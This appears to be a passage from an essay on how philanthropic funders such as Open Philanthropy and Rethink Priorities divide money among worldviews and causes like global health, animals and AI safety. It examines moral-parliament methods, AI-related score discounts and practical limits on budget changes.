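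A cause could also move between categories as the evidence changes. If AI risk came to look less speculative, a funder might eventually want to treat some work on it as reliable. Progress in AI could also affect the other categories. One commenter pointed out that machines may do nearly all useful work more than a century from now, in which case saving human workers today might add nothing to long-run productive capacity. Chappell accepted that this was an important possibility. It would undermine his case for global health, although malaria nets would still help the people who sleep under them just as much.

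### Worldviews in a parliament

Most of the odd results so far arise because each cause sits in one bucket and its funding depends on that bucket's size. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* instead represents worldviews as delegates in an imaginary parliament that divides money among charitable projects. The user gives each worldview delegates in proportion to her credence in it. Every worldview scores every project, so AI safety can draw support from several worldviews, and listing AI and pandemics as two projects does not entitle the pair to more money.

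The user still has to choose a method for turning the scores into a budget. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* divides these methods into democratic ones, which use voting or bargaining, and non-democratic ones, such as My Favourite Theory.

If the user adds delegates for a new worldview, she has changed her credences, so every other group has a smaller share of the parliament. If she only divides an existing group in two, her credences stay the same, but some methods will still give a different budget, as they do with buckets.

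Rethink Priorities used a 2019 survey to build one parliament that resembled the effective altruism community. About two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians. The two largest utilitarian groups both valued present and future individuals equally, but differed over how much weight to give to experiences other than pleasure and pain. Under My Favourite Theory, this parliament strongly favoured projects on catastrophic risk. It also had a large group of egalitarians, who represented people concerned mainly with animals. If the user divided the utilitarians more finely, the egalitarians could become the largest group and control the whole budget, even though the share of utilitarians would be the same.

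With the same delegates, AI's share in this parliament ranged from substantial to zero depending on the method used to allocate the money. When the tool averaged all the worldviews' scores, weighted by credence, it divided the money between AI and shrimp. Ranked-choice voting, which in this tool always picks a single project, gave everything to shrimp. Approval voting and the methods that give each worldview its own budget spread the money across many projects.

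Rethink Priorities built a newer model for its Cross-Cause Fund, which it launched in 2026 to divide donations among funds for global health, animals and catastrophic risks. The model has 14 worldviews and nine methods for combining them. AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons each have a separate candidate fund. Each method allocates a hypothetical $200 million in $2 million steps, lowering a fund's score as it receives more money. The model then averages the nine results, weighted by Rethink Priorities' credence in each method.

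The choice of worldviews matters here mainly because they differ in how much weight they give the far future. In this model, nearly all the expected benefit of preventing an existential catastrophe comes in the distant future, including a period that begins 500 years from now. Most work on catastrophic risk scores very highly under any worldview that gives that period meaningful weight. Some of the 14 worldviews give it no weight, and Rethink Priorities credits this with keeping the results diversified. Without those worldviews, catastrophic risks would presumably get much more of the money. They might still not get all of it, because a grant that could make a catastrophe more likely may score poorly under a very risk-averse worldview.

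The model also cuts the scores of every fund except the AI one by 40%, to allow for the chance that AI makes the other funds' work irrelevant. One reader doubted that this was enough, given that 46% of the money was going to animals. Rethink Priorities answered that raising the cut to 90% would give AI little more and would reduce the total for catastrophic risks, probably because the cut also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work.

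A simple case helps explain why so large a change would do so little for AI. Suppose that under one worldview a grant for hens scores 100 and a grant for AI safety scores 5. Cutting the hen grant's score by 40% leaves it at 60, and even a 90% cut leaves it at 10, twice the score for AI, so this worldview's share of the money still goes to hens. A funder's opinion about AI matters much less once she has given part of her budget to worldviews that would not direct it to AI anyway.

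Rethink Priorities based the 40% figure on its own judgement and informal conversations with several people, including some at AI laboratories. The model currently cuts biosecurity by the same fraction as malaria nets. This is probably too harsh, because some routes to an AI disaster involve biology, and some defences, such as widely available protective equipment, might therefore also help against AI. Rethink Priorities may later give biosecurity and nuclear weapons different cuts.

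### What the arithmetic leaves out

A funder can redraw a boundary faster than her staff can spend the added money. With a budget of $1 billion a year, raising AI's share from 23.3% to 35% means finding another $117 million of good grants, a 50% increase. Giving biosecurity its own bucket would raise its budget from $100 million to $250 million. If the staff cannot find enough good proposals, they must either save the money, which makes the actual share smaller than the one in the table, or accept weaker grants, which do less good.

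Open Philanthropy also wanted its budgets to stay fairly stable. If no budget can grow by more than 10% a year, AI reaches its new level in the fifth year and biosecurity in the tenth. The funder may well have redrawn the boundaries again by then, since Open Philanthropy reorganised in 2021 and again in 2025.

Outside donors weaken the effect further. They supplied roughly a fifth of the money Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. If donors like these choose their own causes, redrawing a boundary affects only the other four-fifths. A change that would otherwise raise AI's share by 11.7 points would then raise it by 9.3.

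The arithmetic also assumes that the funder chooses her boundaries first and accepts whatever shares result. She could instead decide how much to give AI and then draw boundaries that produce that share. To give AI about a third of her money, she could keep the two long-termist worldviews separate. To give it less than a fifth, she could recognize a second animal worldview. There are respectable arguments for both choices, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether she chose the boundaries or the shares first. Dividing the money by credence doesn't prevent this, because she can adjust her credences to produce the share she wants.

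Chappell openly started from a conclusion, writing that something like his scheme seemed necessary to justify substantial support for global health. A commenter replied that Open Philanthropy should be honest about its reasons, and that if its donors simply wanted to spend part of their money on saving lives, nobody had to work backwards to a philosophical rationale. Chappell answered that he wanted Open Philanthropy to change its honest beliefs, and that if the facts turned out to be against global health, he would accept that the money should go elsewhere. His proposal is therefore more than a rationalisation, though a funder who adopted it might be less willing to accept an unwelcome result.

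Readers raised a similar worry about the Cross-Cause Fund. One thought its researchers leaned towards animals and catastrophic risks, and that a model with perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions left plenty of room for those preferences to affect the result. Rethink Priorities disputed this description of its staff. It added that the effects of some inputs are too hard to trace for anyone to steer the result with them easily. Other inputs, such as the moral weight of a hen, have obvious effects, but Rethink Priorities publishes those values, and anyone can replace them and see how the shares change.
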